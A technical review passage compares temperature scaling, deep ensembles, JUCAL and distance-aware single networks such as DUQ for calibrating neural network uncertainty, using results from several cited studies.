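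At any temperature, an ensemble that averages the predictions of scaled networks has an NLL no higher than the average NLL of those networks, on any test set. So a single scaled network should not be expected to beat an ensemble of equally good scaled networks on this measure. Only experiments can show how large the gap is.

### One network against ten

Ashukha and colleagues used four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: VGG16, ResNets with 110 and 164 layers, and a much wider ResNet called WideResNet. They trained each design 128 times on each dataset, for a total of 1,024 networks. On ImageNet, they trained a 50-layer ResNet 50 times. The table compares a single network with an ensemble of ten, both after temperature scaling.

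| Data and network | Error, one network | Error, ten networks | Scaled NLL, one network | Scaled NLL, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 5.8% | 4.6% | 0.223 | 0.148 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 3.7% | 3.0% | 0.125 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 25.4% | 20.8% | 1.087 | 0.794 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 20.9% | 0.938 | 0.805 |

The ensembles' NLL was 14% to 34% lower, so temperature scaling did not make up for having only one network. On ImageNet, five networks had an NLL of 0.823, 0.115 below the temperature-scaled single network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured a difference of 0.150 without scaling. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that correcting overconfidence accounted for less than half of the original improvement.

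Much of the remaining gap reflects accuracy. Calibrated log-likelihood correlated with accuracy at more than 0.95 across all the methods tested, so it is a poor guide to whether an ensemble has better uncertainty estimates than an equally accurate single network. Architecture also matters a great deal. A single WideResNet on CIFAR-100 had a scaled NLL of 0.797, almost the same as an ensemble of ten VGG16 networks, which is one reason to consider a larger network instead of an ensemble.

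The study also tested Monte Carlo dropout and two other methods that build many slightly different networks around one trained network. Variational inference learns a mean and a variance for every weight and draws random weights from the resulting distributions. The K-FAC Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss to set how far each weight can vary. All three methods average the predictions of many forward passes.

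On CIFAR-10, dropout, Laplace and variational inference often looked better than an ordinary network before scaling. After scaling, the ordinary network roughly matched them on three of the four designs. For example, the ordinary WideResNet had an NLL of 0.125, while ten passes gave 0.119 with dropout, 0.122 with Laplace and 0.127 with variational inference. The exception was VGG16, where variational inference reached 0.184 and Laplace 0.201, against 0.223 for the ordinary network. Ten separately trained networks did better than all three methods on every design. On familiar images, temperature scaling therefore gave most of the benefit of the three methods by adjusting a single number, and it needs only one pass.

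### Counting in networks

An NLL difference of 0.03 means little to someone who doesn't know the dataset. Ashukha and colleagues therefore convert each result into the number of separately trained networks that would do equally well. They call this the deep ensemble equivalent (DEE). For a method m that uses k forward passes, it is the smallest ensemble size l that reaches the same calibrated log-likelihood:

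DEEₘ(k) = min { l ≥ 1 : CLL_ensemble(l) ≥ CLLₘ(k) }

The ensemble's CLL is averaged over several ensembles of the same size, and straight lines between whole numbers of networks allow fractional scores.

On ImageNet, a snapshot ensemble with ten members had a scaled NLL of 0.843. An ensemble of three separately trained networks did slightly worse and an ensemble of four did better, which gives the snapshot ensemble a DEE of 3.2. With 50 snapshots the DEE rose only to 4.2, so running 50 networks gave the benefit of about four. Fifty passes with variational inference had a DEE of 1.2, and 50 with Laplace had 1.0. On the CIFAR datasets, 100 passes with dropout had a DEE between 1.1 and 1.5. A single temperature-scaled network has a DEE of about 1, more or less by definition.

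At the same number of forward passes, deep ensembles were nearly always the best method. The exception was WideResNet on CIFAR-10, where a snapshot ensemble of about 70 snapshots matched 100 separately trained networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the separate networks needed longer training. The DEE score exaggerates differences between very good methods, because large ensembles improve slowly as networks are added. Going from 10 to 50 networks on ImageNet lowered the NLL by only 0.017, so a small improvement in NLL could raise the DEE by dozens of networks.

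On the CIFAR datasets, snapshot methods typically needed two to five times less training time than a deep ensemble of the same quality, but running them could take up to 25 times more computation. For a model that is trained once and used millions of times, the computation needed to run it matters more than the training time.

With test-time augmentation, a single network can come close to an ensemble by making many passes over each image. One ResNet-50 reached a scaled NLL of 0.805 on ImageNet with 50 passes per image, the same as ten networks without augmentation. With ten passes, its NLL was 0.851, well short of the ensemble. Augmentation therefore saves training time and storage but does not reduce the computation needed for prediction, and it is no substitute for an ensemble when the limit is one pass. It also helped less on the small CIFAR images, where there is less to crop.

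### Measures that can mislead

Many comparisons use ECE, which can rank a worse model first. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example of a two-member ensemble in which each member predicts either 0.25 or 0.75 for class A, with all four combinations equally common. A never occurs when both predict 0.25, always occurs when both predict 0.75, and occurs half the time when they disagree. Each member is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Their average is underconfident whenever they agree, so the ensemble's ECE is 0.125. But the ensemble has a better NLL than either member (0.490 against 0.562) and a better Brier score (0.156 against 0.188).

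Ashukha and colleagues add that the bias in ECE estimates can differ between models. They tested a refinement of ECE that covers all classes, puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, and ignores very small probabilities. The ranking of methods still changed with the number of bins and the probability cutoff. A small difference in ECE between a scaled network and an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

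AUROC for catching mistakes has a different problem. The positive cases are the model's own errors, so two models with different errors are scored against different labels. Suppose a network gets 80 of 100 inputs right and gives a confidence of 0.5 to ten of its errors and 0.9 to everything else. Half its errors rank below every correct answer and the other half tie with them, so its AUROC is 0.75. A second model corrects the ten low-confidence errors and gives every input a confidence of 0.9. Its AUROC is only 0.5, although it is more accurate and no worse on any input.

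Ashukha and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the share of predictions that the user rejects, starting with the least confident. In this example, the second model is better at every point. Its accuracy is 90% with no rejections, against 80% for the first model, and still 90% on average with ten rejections, against 89%. Rejecting a fixed share is also safer than using a fixed confidence threshold, which is sensitive to the temperature. AUROC is usually fine for comparing models at OOD detection, where the positive cases are the same inputs for every model.

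### Results outside image classification

Two smaller studies compared temperature scaling with averaging on other kinds of data. Both favor averaging, although the first study's results are closer than its conclusion suggests. In *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction*, Reich, Mueller and Andrews (2020) studied the task of finding the names of people, places and organizations in German news text. This is a structured prediction task because the output is a sequence of labels, one for each word. They trained nine models from the same pretrained language model and fitted temperatures on validation data. Since most words are not names, they measured calibration on a balanced selection of the most confident predictions for each type of name. F1 combines the share of names found with the share of proposed names that are correct, and higher is better.

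| Model | F1 | Balanced ECE | Balanced Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 81.7 | 0.085 | 0.094 |
| One model, scaled | 81.7 | 0.041 | 0.081 |
| Nine models | 83.5 | 0.043 | 0.080 |
| Nine models, scaled | 83.3 | 0.034 | 0.080 |

Reich and colleagues conclude that scaling did not surpass the calibration of ensembles. But the scaled single model had a slightly lower balanced ECE than the unscaled ensemble, and their balanced Brier scores were almost equal. When both were scaled, the ensemble was ahead by 0.007 in ECE. I would not read much into a gap that small on one dataset. The ensemble's lead of nearly two points in F1 is more persuasive, especially since each member was trained on a tenth less data than the single models. We should expect this lead if scaling fixes calibration and averaging also fixes wrong predictions.

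Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022), in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, trained ten networks on each of seven datasets of computer simulations and fitted temperatures on 1,000 held-out samples. The networks predicted how a column buckles under load in six of the datasets and which parts of a material crack in the seventh. Averaging the ten networks lowered error and ECE on all seven datasets. Temperature scaling a single network had small and inconsistent effects, and it slightly raised the ECE on the crack data.

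This looks worse for temperature scaling than the image results, but Mohammadzadeh and colleagues measured calibration only by ECE. They chose the temperature to minimize NLL, so it could have improved NLL without improving ECE. The crack data were also an unusually hard case for a single temperature. Only 2.9% of the points were damaged, and the network's training loss rewarded overlap between the predicted and actual cracks instead of accurate probabilities. The researchers caution that their findings may not carry over to other data.

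Few more recent papers directly compare a temperature-scaled plain network with an ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that ensembles of four or eight networks outperformed their individual members in all four settings they tested, which included images, graphs and text. This was guaranteed for NLL, but they also reported it for accuracy.

Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, tried to detect an irregular heartbeat from pulse signals recorded at the wrist. They used two network designs, and scaling mattered more than averaging for both. Unscaled ensembles had NLLs of 0.927 and 0.973, and scaling lowered these to 0.734 and 0.692. Scaled Monte Carlo dropout did about as well, at 0.749 and 0.691. They also tested Venn-ABERS, a correction related to isotonic regression, but not a plain network with temperature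 scaling. Venn-ABERS scored 0.739 and 0.691, nearly the same as the scaled ensembles. Its AUROC matched the plain network's on both designs, which suggests that it was correcting that network's output and needed only one pass.

This is the most encouraging result for a single network, but it is weak evidence about familiar data. The test recordings came from 24 people, none of whom were in the training set, so differences between patients may have caused much of the overconfidence. The scores are also poor in absolute terms. If they are averages computed with natural logarithms, always predicting 0.5 would score 0.693, about the same as the best of these scaled models.

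## Temperature scaling applied to an ensemble

A user who can train and run several networks can also fit a temperature. In the heartbeat study, adding temperature scaling lowered the ensembles' NLL by more than a fifth. But averaging the networks' predictions also lowers confidence, so a temperature that suits each network can be wrong for their average.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measure this effect in two-class problems with a score they call the deviation from calibration. Let p be the predicted probability of class A, and let y be 1 if the true class is A and 0 otherwise:

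DC(p) = E[(y − p)²] − E[p(1 − p)]

The first term is the average squared error of the predictions. The second is the expected value of that error if the true classes occurred with the predicted probabilities. An overconfident model makes larger errors than its probabilities imply, so its score is positive. An underconfident model has a negative score, and a calibrated one has a score of zero. An uncalibrated model can also score zero if its overconfidence on some inputs offsets its underconfidence on others.

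If the user averages several models with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the score of the average is:

DC(Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ DC(pᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²]

The deviation of the ensemble's averaged prediction equals the members' average deviation minus a term for their disagreement. That term is never negative and is zero only if the members always agree.

Suppose two equally weighted members give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on some input. The double sum counts the pair in both orders, so the subtracted term is 2 × ½ × ½ × 0.4² = 0.08. Half of this comes from better predictions, because the averaged probability of 0.7 has a squared error 0.04 below the members' mean squared error, whichever class is right. The other half comes from lower confidence, because averaging raises the error implied by the probabilities, p(1 − p), by 0.04, from a mean of 0.17 for the members to 0.21 for the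 average.

This can improve or worsen calibration. If A is the right answer for 70% of such inputs, the members' average deviation is 0.08, and averaging removes it. If A is right for 90%, the members' average deviation is zero and the ensemble's is −0.08, so the ensemble is underconfident.

If the members are each calibrated but differ, their average is therefore always underconfident. In the earlier example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, the two calibrated members disagreed by 0.5 on half the inputs, so the subtracted term is 0.0625 and the ensemble's deviation is −0.0625. The ensemble still had the better NLL and Brier score, so it makes more sense to correct the underconfidence after averaging than to avoid averaging.

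The formula covers only two classes, but averaging has a similar effect with any number, since the entropy of an averaged prediction is never lower than the members' mean entropy. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on each of three image datasets and found that the averaged predictions were consistently less confident than those of the individual networks. They found the same with Monte Carlo dropout. In one test on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.049 for individual dropout models and 0.091 for an average of twenty.

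### What to fit the temperature to

There are three main ways to combine scaling with averaging. In the first, the user fits a separate temperature Tₘ to each member, so that each has the lowest possible NLL on its own, and then averages the scaled predictions:

p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ softmax(zₘ / Tₘ)

In the second, which Rahaman and Thiery call pool-then-calibrate, the user averages the unscaled probabilities and then scales the result with one temperature. The average has no logits of its own, so the user rescales the probabilities directly:

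pₖ = p̄ₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ p̄ⱼ^(1/T)

In the third, the user scales all the members with one shared temperature before averaging, but chooses it to minimize the NLL of the average:

p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ softmax(zₘ / T)

Temperature scaling can change an ensemble's predicted class if it is applied before the members' probabilities are averaged, but not if it is applied afterward. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and three members give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.35 and 0.35. The average is 0.53, so the ensemble predicts A. If each member is first scaled with a shared temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.99, 0.22 and 0.22. Their average is 0.48, so the ensemble predicts B.

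Rahaman and Thiery compared the first two methods using the whole CIFAR-100 training set.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| One network, scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble, unscaled | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Ensemble, each member scaled first | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

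The unscaled networks were overconfident, and averaging them corrected part of this. Scaling each network first removed the overconfidence, so averaging then made the ensemble substantially underconfident. Its ECE was more than twice that of the unscaled ensemble.

Whether the single network or an ensemble does better in the table also depends on the measure. The scaled single network has a lower ECE than every ensemble but a higher NLL than all of them, including the badly calibrated one. Scaling lowered the single network's NLL by 0.10 but the ensemble's by only 0.012, because averaging had already corrected much of the overconfidence.

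The third method did about as well as the second in Rahaman and Thiery's experiments. The best shared temperature left the individual networks slightly overconfident and their average nearly calibrated, as expected from the formula. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared the same two methods on their four kinds of data, with one run of each, and found almost identical NLL and ECE. So on familiar data, it seems to matter little whether scaling comes before or after averaging, as long as the user chooses the temperature for the ensemble's predictions rather than for each member's. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, had also found that calibrated members can produce an underconfident ensemble. On shifted data, however, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that scaling before averaging gives better calibration.

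Rahaman and Thiery also tried replacing the ordinary average with a median or with an average that leaves out extreme predictions. Neither consistently improved the results.

### Small datasets and mixup

Scaling made a much larger difference when Rahaman and Thiery had little training data. In their main experiment they used only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 950 were for training and 50 for fitting the temperature. They trained 30 networks with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training examples:

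x* = γx + (1 − γ)x′, y* = γy + (1 − γ)y′

Here x and x′ are two images, y and y′ are their labels written as lists of class probabilities, and γ is a random number between 0 and 1. An image blended from 70% cat and 30% truck has a label with the same proportions. Mixup raised a single network's accuracy from 63.7% to 66.5%, but training on mixed labels also lowers confidence, and averaging the ensemble members' predictions lowered it further.

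The table gives the results for this experiment and four others, all with mixup. The diabetic retinopathy images are photographs of the retina, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The single networks are not temperature-scaled.

| Data (images available) | ECE, one network | ECE, ensemble | ECE, ensemble scaled after averaging | NLL, ensemble | NLL, ensemble scaled after averaging |
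|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,000) | 0.073 | 0.139 | 0.049 | 0.961 | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-100 (5,000) | 0.054 | 0.178 | 0.021 | 1.911 | 1.787 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (5,000) | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.641 | 0.637 |
| Imagenette (1,000) | 0.145 | 0.182 | 0.035 | 0.753 | 0.638 |
| MNIST (500) | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.021 | 0.351 | 0.306 |

Averaging raised the ECE on all five datasets. Scaling the average then cut it by more than half on four of them and by about 40% on the retinal images. The best temperature was always below 1, which confirms that the ensembles were underconfident.

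Fifty images are very few for fitting even one parameter. Across different choices of the 50, the ECE of the scaled CIFAR-10 ensemble had a mean of 0.049 and a standard deviation of 0.029. A second set of runs gave a mean of 0.033. A user with only 50 images could easily get an ECE well above or below these means, though probably still better than 0.139.

Most of the fall in confidence came from the first few networks. An ensemble of four unscaled networks had an ECE of 0.124 on CIFAR-10, and an ensemble of 15 had 0.139. Scaling improved the Brier score more than adding members did. Four networks with a fitted temperature had a Brier score of 0.415 (summed over the classes), while 15 without one had 0.432.

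Rahaman and Thiery also report that scaling helped the CIFAR-10 ensemble separate familiar images from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes. It widened the gap between the two groups' median entropies from 0.359 to 0.521. This is weak evidence of better OOD detection, because a temperature below 1 can widen the gap between medians while hardly changing how the inputs rank by entropy. An AUROC would have been more informative because it depends only on that ranking.

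### When the members are already well tuned

Fredsgaard and Schmidt used ordinary training sets without mixup and chose the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to suit a single network. For the results below, they held back 5% of the data to fit the temperatures. The ensembles had four members for images and molecules, and eight for the other two tasks.

| Data | ECE, one member | ECE, one member scaled | ECE, ensemble | ECE, ensemble with each member scaled | ECE, ensemble with a shared temperature |
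|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| News texts | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| Molecules | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Forest cover, tabular | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

On the images and the news texts, scaling each member separately improved the members but made the ensemble worse. For the news texts, it more than halved the members' ECE but doubled the ensemble's. On the molecules, both kinds of scaling raised the ensemble's ECE, possibly because 5% of that dataset is only about 160 examples. The tabular models were already so well calibrated that there was almost nothing to correct.

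A shared temperature was usually the better choice, but it had little effect, changing the ensemble's NLL by no more than 0.003 on any of the four tasks. The difference from Rahaman and Thiery's results makes sense if the formula is read as a balance between the networks' overconfidence and the confidence that averaging removes. Mixup made Rahaman and Thiery's networks underconfident, and averaging lowered confidence further. Ordinary networks are often overconfident by roughly as much as averaging lowers their confidence, and then the ensemble needs little correction. A user cannot tell in advance which case applies, but can find out by fitting one temperature, which takes little compute.

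The network that performs best on its own is also not necessarily the best ensemble member. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt chose the weight decay by the ensemble's NLL, the best setting was weaker than for a single network on three of the four tasks. This lowered the CIFAR-10 ensemble's ECE from 0.009 to 0.006 and the molecule ensemble's error rate from 19.2% to 18.5%. They got more consistent gains by stopping training when the ensemble's validation NLL stopped improving, rather than stopping each member when its own did. The members then trained for longer and generally had worse NLL individually, but the ensemble had lower NLL and fewer errors. Adding temperature scaling gave no consistent further improvement.

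An ensemble of networks that were tuned individually is therefore usually a slightly weak baseline for comparison with single models. The differences are small, however, and tuning weight decay for the ensemble requires training a whole ensemble for every setting.

### Scaling the disagreement separately

A single temperature cannot correct an ensemble that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Rahaman and Thiery used features from a separate network to measure how far each CIFAR-10 test image was from the nearest training image. Their ensembles became more overconfident, or less underconfident, as the distance grew. This pattern remained after they applied temperature scaling to each member.

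In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) argue that how much an ensemble's members disagree depends on settings such as the learning rate and weight decay, which people choose for other reasons. The disagreement may therefore be too small even when the individual members are too unsure. No single temperature can fix both problems, so they try to correct them by fitting two numbers.

JUCAL, short for Joint Uncertainty Calibration, starts from the members' logits zₘ for an input. It first divides them all by a constant c₁, exactly as with a shared temperature. It then takes the mean of the members' scaled logits and multiplies each member's distance from this mean by a second constant, c₂. A value above 1 stretches the disagreement and a value below 1 shrinks it. Finally, it applies softmax to each member's adjusted logits and averages the probabilities. Writing z̄ for the mean of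 the original logits, the whole calculation is:

p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ softmax( [z̄ + c₂(zₘ − z̄)] / c₁ )

If c₂ is 1, this is the shared-temperature method. If c₂ is 0, the disagreement disappears, leaving only the mean logits. The user picks the pair (c₁, c₂) that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. Heiss and colleagues search a coarse grid, then a finer one around the best pair.

An earlier example shows what the second constant adds. Three members gave class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on one input, and all gave 0.7 on another. Both averages are 0.7, so scaling after averaging must give both inputs the same probability. With c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 2, JUCAL lowers the probability to 0.66 for the first input, where the members disagree, and raises it to 0.74 for the second, where they agree.

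Heiss and colleagues describe c₁ as mainly adjusting aleatoric uncertainty and c₂ epistemic uncertainty, though each affects both. Because JUCAL can change how inputs rank by confidence, it can help with selective prediction, where scaling after averaging has almost no effect. On SetFit, one of the three-class text tasks described below, they found that a five-member ensemble's accuracy, averaged over all rejection rates, was 89.2% both with and without ordinary scaling and 92.4% with JUCAL.

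### Five members against fifty

The main experiments used stored predictions from language models that other researchers had fine-tuned for six text classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and judging whether a film review is positive. The models ranged from 17 million to 770 million parameters. For each task, a greedy procedure built ensembles of 5 and 50 models by repeatedly adding whichever model lowered the validation NLL most. The members differ in design as well as in their random starts, so these are not deep ensembles in the strict sense.

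The table gives the test NLL for models trained on the full datasets. "Scaled" means scaled after averaging.

| Task | 5 members, scaled | 50 members, scaled | 5 members, JUCAL | 50 members, JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| News | 0.162 | 0.151 | 0.148 | 0.142 |
| SST-2 | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.109 |
| SetFit | 0.543 | 0.531 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Tweet | 0.501 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.468 |
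| IMDB | 0.102 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.098 |

Five members with JUCAL had a lower NLL than 50 scaled members on four of the six tasks, and came very close on the other two. When the models were trained on a tenth of the data, the five members had a lower NLL only on DBpedia, nearly tied on News, and did worse on the other four tasks. Models trained on less data probably make more varied mistakes, which would leave more for a large ensemble to average out.

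The SetFit result deserves less weight than its size suggests. The scaled 50-member ensemble had a higher NLL with the full training data (0.531) than with a tenth of it (0.359), although more data would be expected to lower the NLL. This is probably because the greedy procedure had only 25 models to choose from with the full data, compared with 100 with the smaller set, so the full-data ensemble may have lacked good candidates.

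In these experiments, scaling members before averaging was the second-best method overall on NLL and several other measures, ahead of scaling after averaging, but it was among the worst on ECE. Rahaman and Thiery had found it worse than scaling after averaging on both NLL and ECE. The mixed designs of the language models could partly explain the difference, since members with very different levels of confidence may benefit more from being scaled separately.

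JUCAL adds little computation. Fitting the two constants took less than 13 minutes on an ordinary processor, even with 112,000 held-out examples and 50 members. But it needs labeled data, and the smallest held-out set in the text experiments had about 5,000 examples. Heiss and colleagues list their reliance on large calibration sets as a limitation. Fitting a second constant would be riskier with the 50 images that Rahaman and Thiery had.

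These results weaken the argument that single models are preferable because they need less compute, but by less than the comparison of 5 members with 50 implies. Cutting an ensemble from 50 members to 5 saves up to 90% of its forward passes, though the saving is smaller on DBpedia and SetFit, where only 25 models were available and the 50 members had to include repeats. More importantly, few people would run 50 networks. Ashukha and colleagues' ImageNet results already showed that five networks give most of the benefit of a much larger ensemble, so the practical choice was usually between one network and about five. JUCAL improves an ensemble of five but doesn't reduce the compute needed to run it.

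The extra training an ensemble needs may matter less than it seems to. Heiss and colleagues point out that developers often train many versions of a model anyway while searching for good settings, and can build an ensemble from the versions they would otherwise discard.

JUCAL needs at least two ensemble members that disagree, so it cannot help a user limited to one network. A single network's logits equal their mean, so c₂ has no deviation to scale and the method becomes ordinary temperature scaling.

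## Networks that track distance from the training data

A single network can use the distance between an input and its training examples as a sign of uncertainty, whereas an ensemble uses disagreement among its members. Most methods measure this distance between the input's features and those of the training examples, where features are the list of numbers that the network's last layer turns into logits. This works only if inputs unlike the training data also have features unlike those of the training data, which ordinary training does not ensure.

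### Feature collapse

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. A classifier receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both within a few units of zero in the training data. Apart from a little noise, the label depends only on whether x₁ is positive. The best classifier ignores x₂, so training does not push a network to keep x₂ in its features.

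Suppose the trained network then receives x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1,000. This input is nothing like the training data, but a network that has discarded x₂ gives it the same features as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Any score computed from the features is therefore the same for both inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse.

Whether ignoring x₂ does any harm depends on what x₂ is. If it is a blood test result, a doctor would want a warning about a value of 1,000, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network should ignore it. The training data can't be used to tell which kind of feature x₂ is, and forcing a network to keep information it doesn't need for classification can lower its accuracy.

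A second problem is that the usual output layer bases its confidence on how far the features are from the boundary between classes, so the network can become more confident as an input moves away from all the training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this for a deep ensemble on a standard toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. The ensemble was uncertain only near the boundary, because its members had all learned nearly the same one. They attribute this similarity to the simplicity of the problem and expect members to differ more on complex data.

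Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, work out what a model should predict for unfamiliar inputs if it wants the best score in the worst case. For the Brier score, NLL and related scores, the answer is a mixture:

p(y | x) = f(x) · p_familiar(y | x) + (1 − f(x)) · 1/K

Here f(x) is the probability that x comes from the familiar region, p_familiar is the class probabilities the model learned there, and K is the number of classes. With two classes, a learned confidence of 0.9 and f(x) = 0.5, the best prediction is 0.7. The worst-case assumption is cautious, and Liu and colleagues note that a model trained on trucks could sensibly give a pickup truck a probability above 1/K for "truck". The argument shows that a model needs some estimate of familiarity, but using distance as that estimate is a further assumption.

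### Limits on stretching and shrinking

The proposed remedy for feature collapse is to limit how much the network can change distances. If h(x) is the list of features for input x, and d is a distance between inputs, the network should satisfy:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs and some constants 0 < L₁ < L₂. Mathematicians call this the bi-Lipschitz condition. The upper limit makes the features smooth, so that a tiny change in the input cannot move them far. The lower limit makes them sensitive, so that different inputs cannot share the same features. The upper limit alone is not enough, because a network that gives every input the same features satisfies it perfectly.

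In the two-number example, keeping only x₁ breaks the lower limit because two inputs 1,000 apart have identical features. Keeping x₁ and 0.1 · x₂ satisfies both limits with L₁ = 0.1 and L₂ = 1. Their features are then 100 apart, which is easy to detect.

#### Gradient penalties

One way to encourage both properties is to add a penalty to the training loss. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

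K_c is the network's score for class c, the gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the total score changes as the input changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the gradient's length moves above or below 1. In the crescent problem, a one-sided version that penalized only long gradients left the network confident in some regions far from the training data.

The penalty slows training because it requires calculating the gradient with respect to the input at every step. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 seconds without it. An ordinary network took 21 seconds, and five ordinary networks took 105. Training with the penalty therefore took about as long as training a five-member ensemble, though prediction was still faster.

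It is also unclear why the penalty works. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, because the penalty does not affect directions at right angles to the gradient. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the total score can be sensitive to changes in one direction and insensitive to small changes in the other 3,071.

The penalty has been hard to use on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training with it failed to produce a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The researchers blamed the penalty and replaced it with spectral normalization. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead replaces the penalty with a network whose construction guarantees both limits.

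#### Spectral normalization

The more common method relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it:

h(x) = x + g(x)

If g multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most α, where α < 1, adding g(x) to x cannot cancel that distance. One block multiplies the distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, and B blocks in a row multiply it by a factor between (1 − α)ᴮ and (1 + α)ᴮ.

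To control α, the training program estimates the spectral norm of each weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If the estimate s is larger than a chosen limit c, the program replaces W with cW/s. This takes much less computation than a gradient penalty.

The guarantee is loose, however. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, distances could still shrink to a thousandth of their original size or grow 58-fold. In practice, even this guarantee usually does not hold:

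- Convolutional networks need a looser limit to stay accurate. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) used c = 3, and the theorem gives no lower limit on distances once α reaches 1.
- Batch normalization layers, which rescale features during training, can stretch distances too. The same researchers measured factors of up to about 12 in ordinary networks, so they extended the limit to these layers.
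- The theorem assumes that inputs and features have the same number of dimensions. Their network reduced the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image to 640 features, so some different images must share the same features.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), an earlier paper on the method that Liu and colleagues later refined, raises the possibility that another mechanism explains the good results. Reversible networks, which can reconstruct the input from the features, give a stronger guarantee but need much more memory and can be hard to train.

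#### What distance means for an image

Even a perfect guarantee would apply only to distances between raw inputs, which often have little to do with meaning. Shifting a photograph slightly changes many pixels but not what it shows, while adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Liu and colleagues answer that limits on raw distance still imply some limits on meaningful distance, as long as the two differ by a bounded factor. This is true but gives little reassurance, because the factor could be huge. They also suggest data augmentation to teach the network which changes matter. AugMix, which trains on randomly altered and blended copies of each image, raised their method's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers from 0.960 to 0.976. The same training without spectral normalization gave 0.978.

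### DUQ: distance to a class center

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 paper, replaces the softmax layer with one center, or centroid, per class. The score for class c is:

K_c(x) = exp( −‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

The matrix W_c selects the features that matter for class c, e_c is the centroid, which has n entries, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. At σ = 0.1, a typical difference of 0.05 per entry gives a score of 0.88, a difference of 0.2 gives 0.14, and 0.3 gives 0.01.

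DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and uses that score as its measure of certainty. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores do not have to add up to 1, so DUQ can give every class a low score. Training pulls each example toward the centroid of its class and pushes it away from the others, while each centroid follows a moving average of its class. DUQ does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, since an ambiguous digit and an unknown symbol can both be far from the nearest centroid.

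The table gives the AUROC for two tests of OOD detection. The first tests how well networks trained on small pictures of clothing distinguish such pictures from handwritten digits.

| Method | Clothing vs. digits | CIFAR-10 vs. house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| DUQ without gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with gradient penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Five softmax networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |

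DUQ easily beat the ensemble on the first test and roughly matched it on the second, where an ensemble of three networks scored 0.926 and one of ten scored 0.941. The penalty contributed little to the clothing result, since the distance-based output alone scored 0.948. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty moved DUQ from below an ordinary network's score to above it.

The penalty also lowered DUQ's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%, two points below a five-member ensemble's 95.2%. When van Amersfoort and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with images of house numbers and rejected the least certain inputs, DUQ and the ensemble had similar accuracy on the rest. At prediction time, DUQ took 25% longer than one softmax network and was about four times faster than the ensemble.

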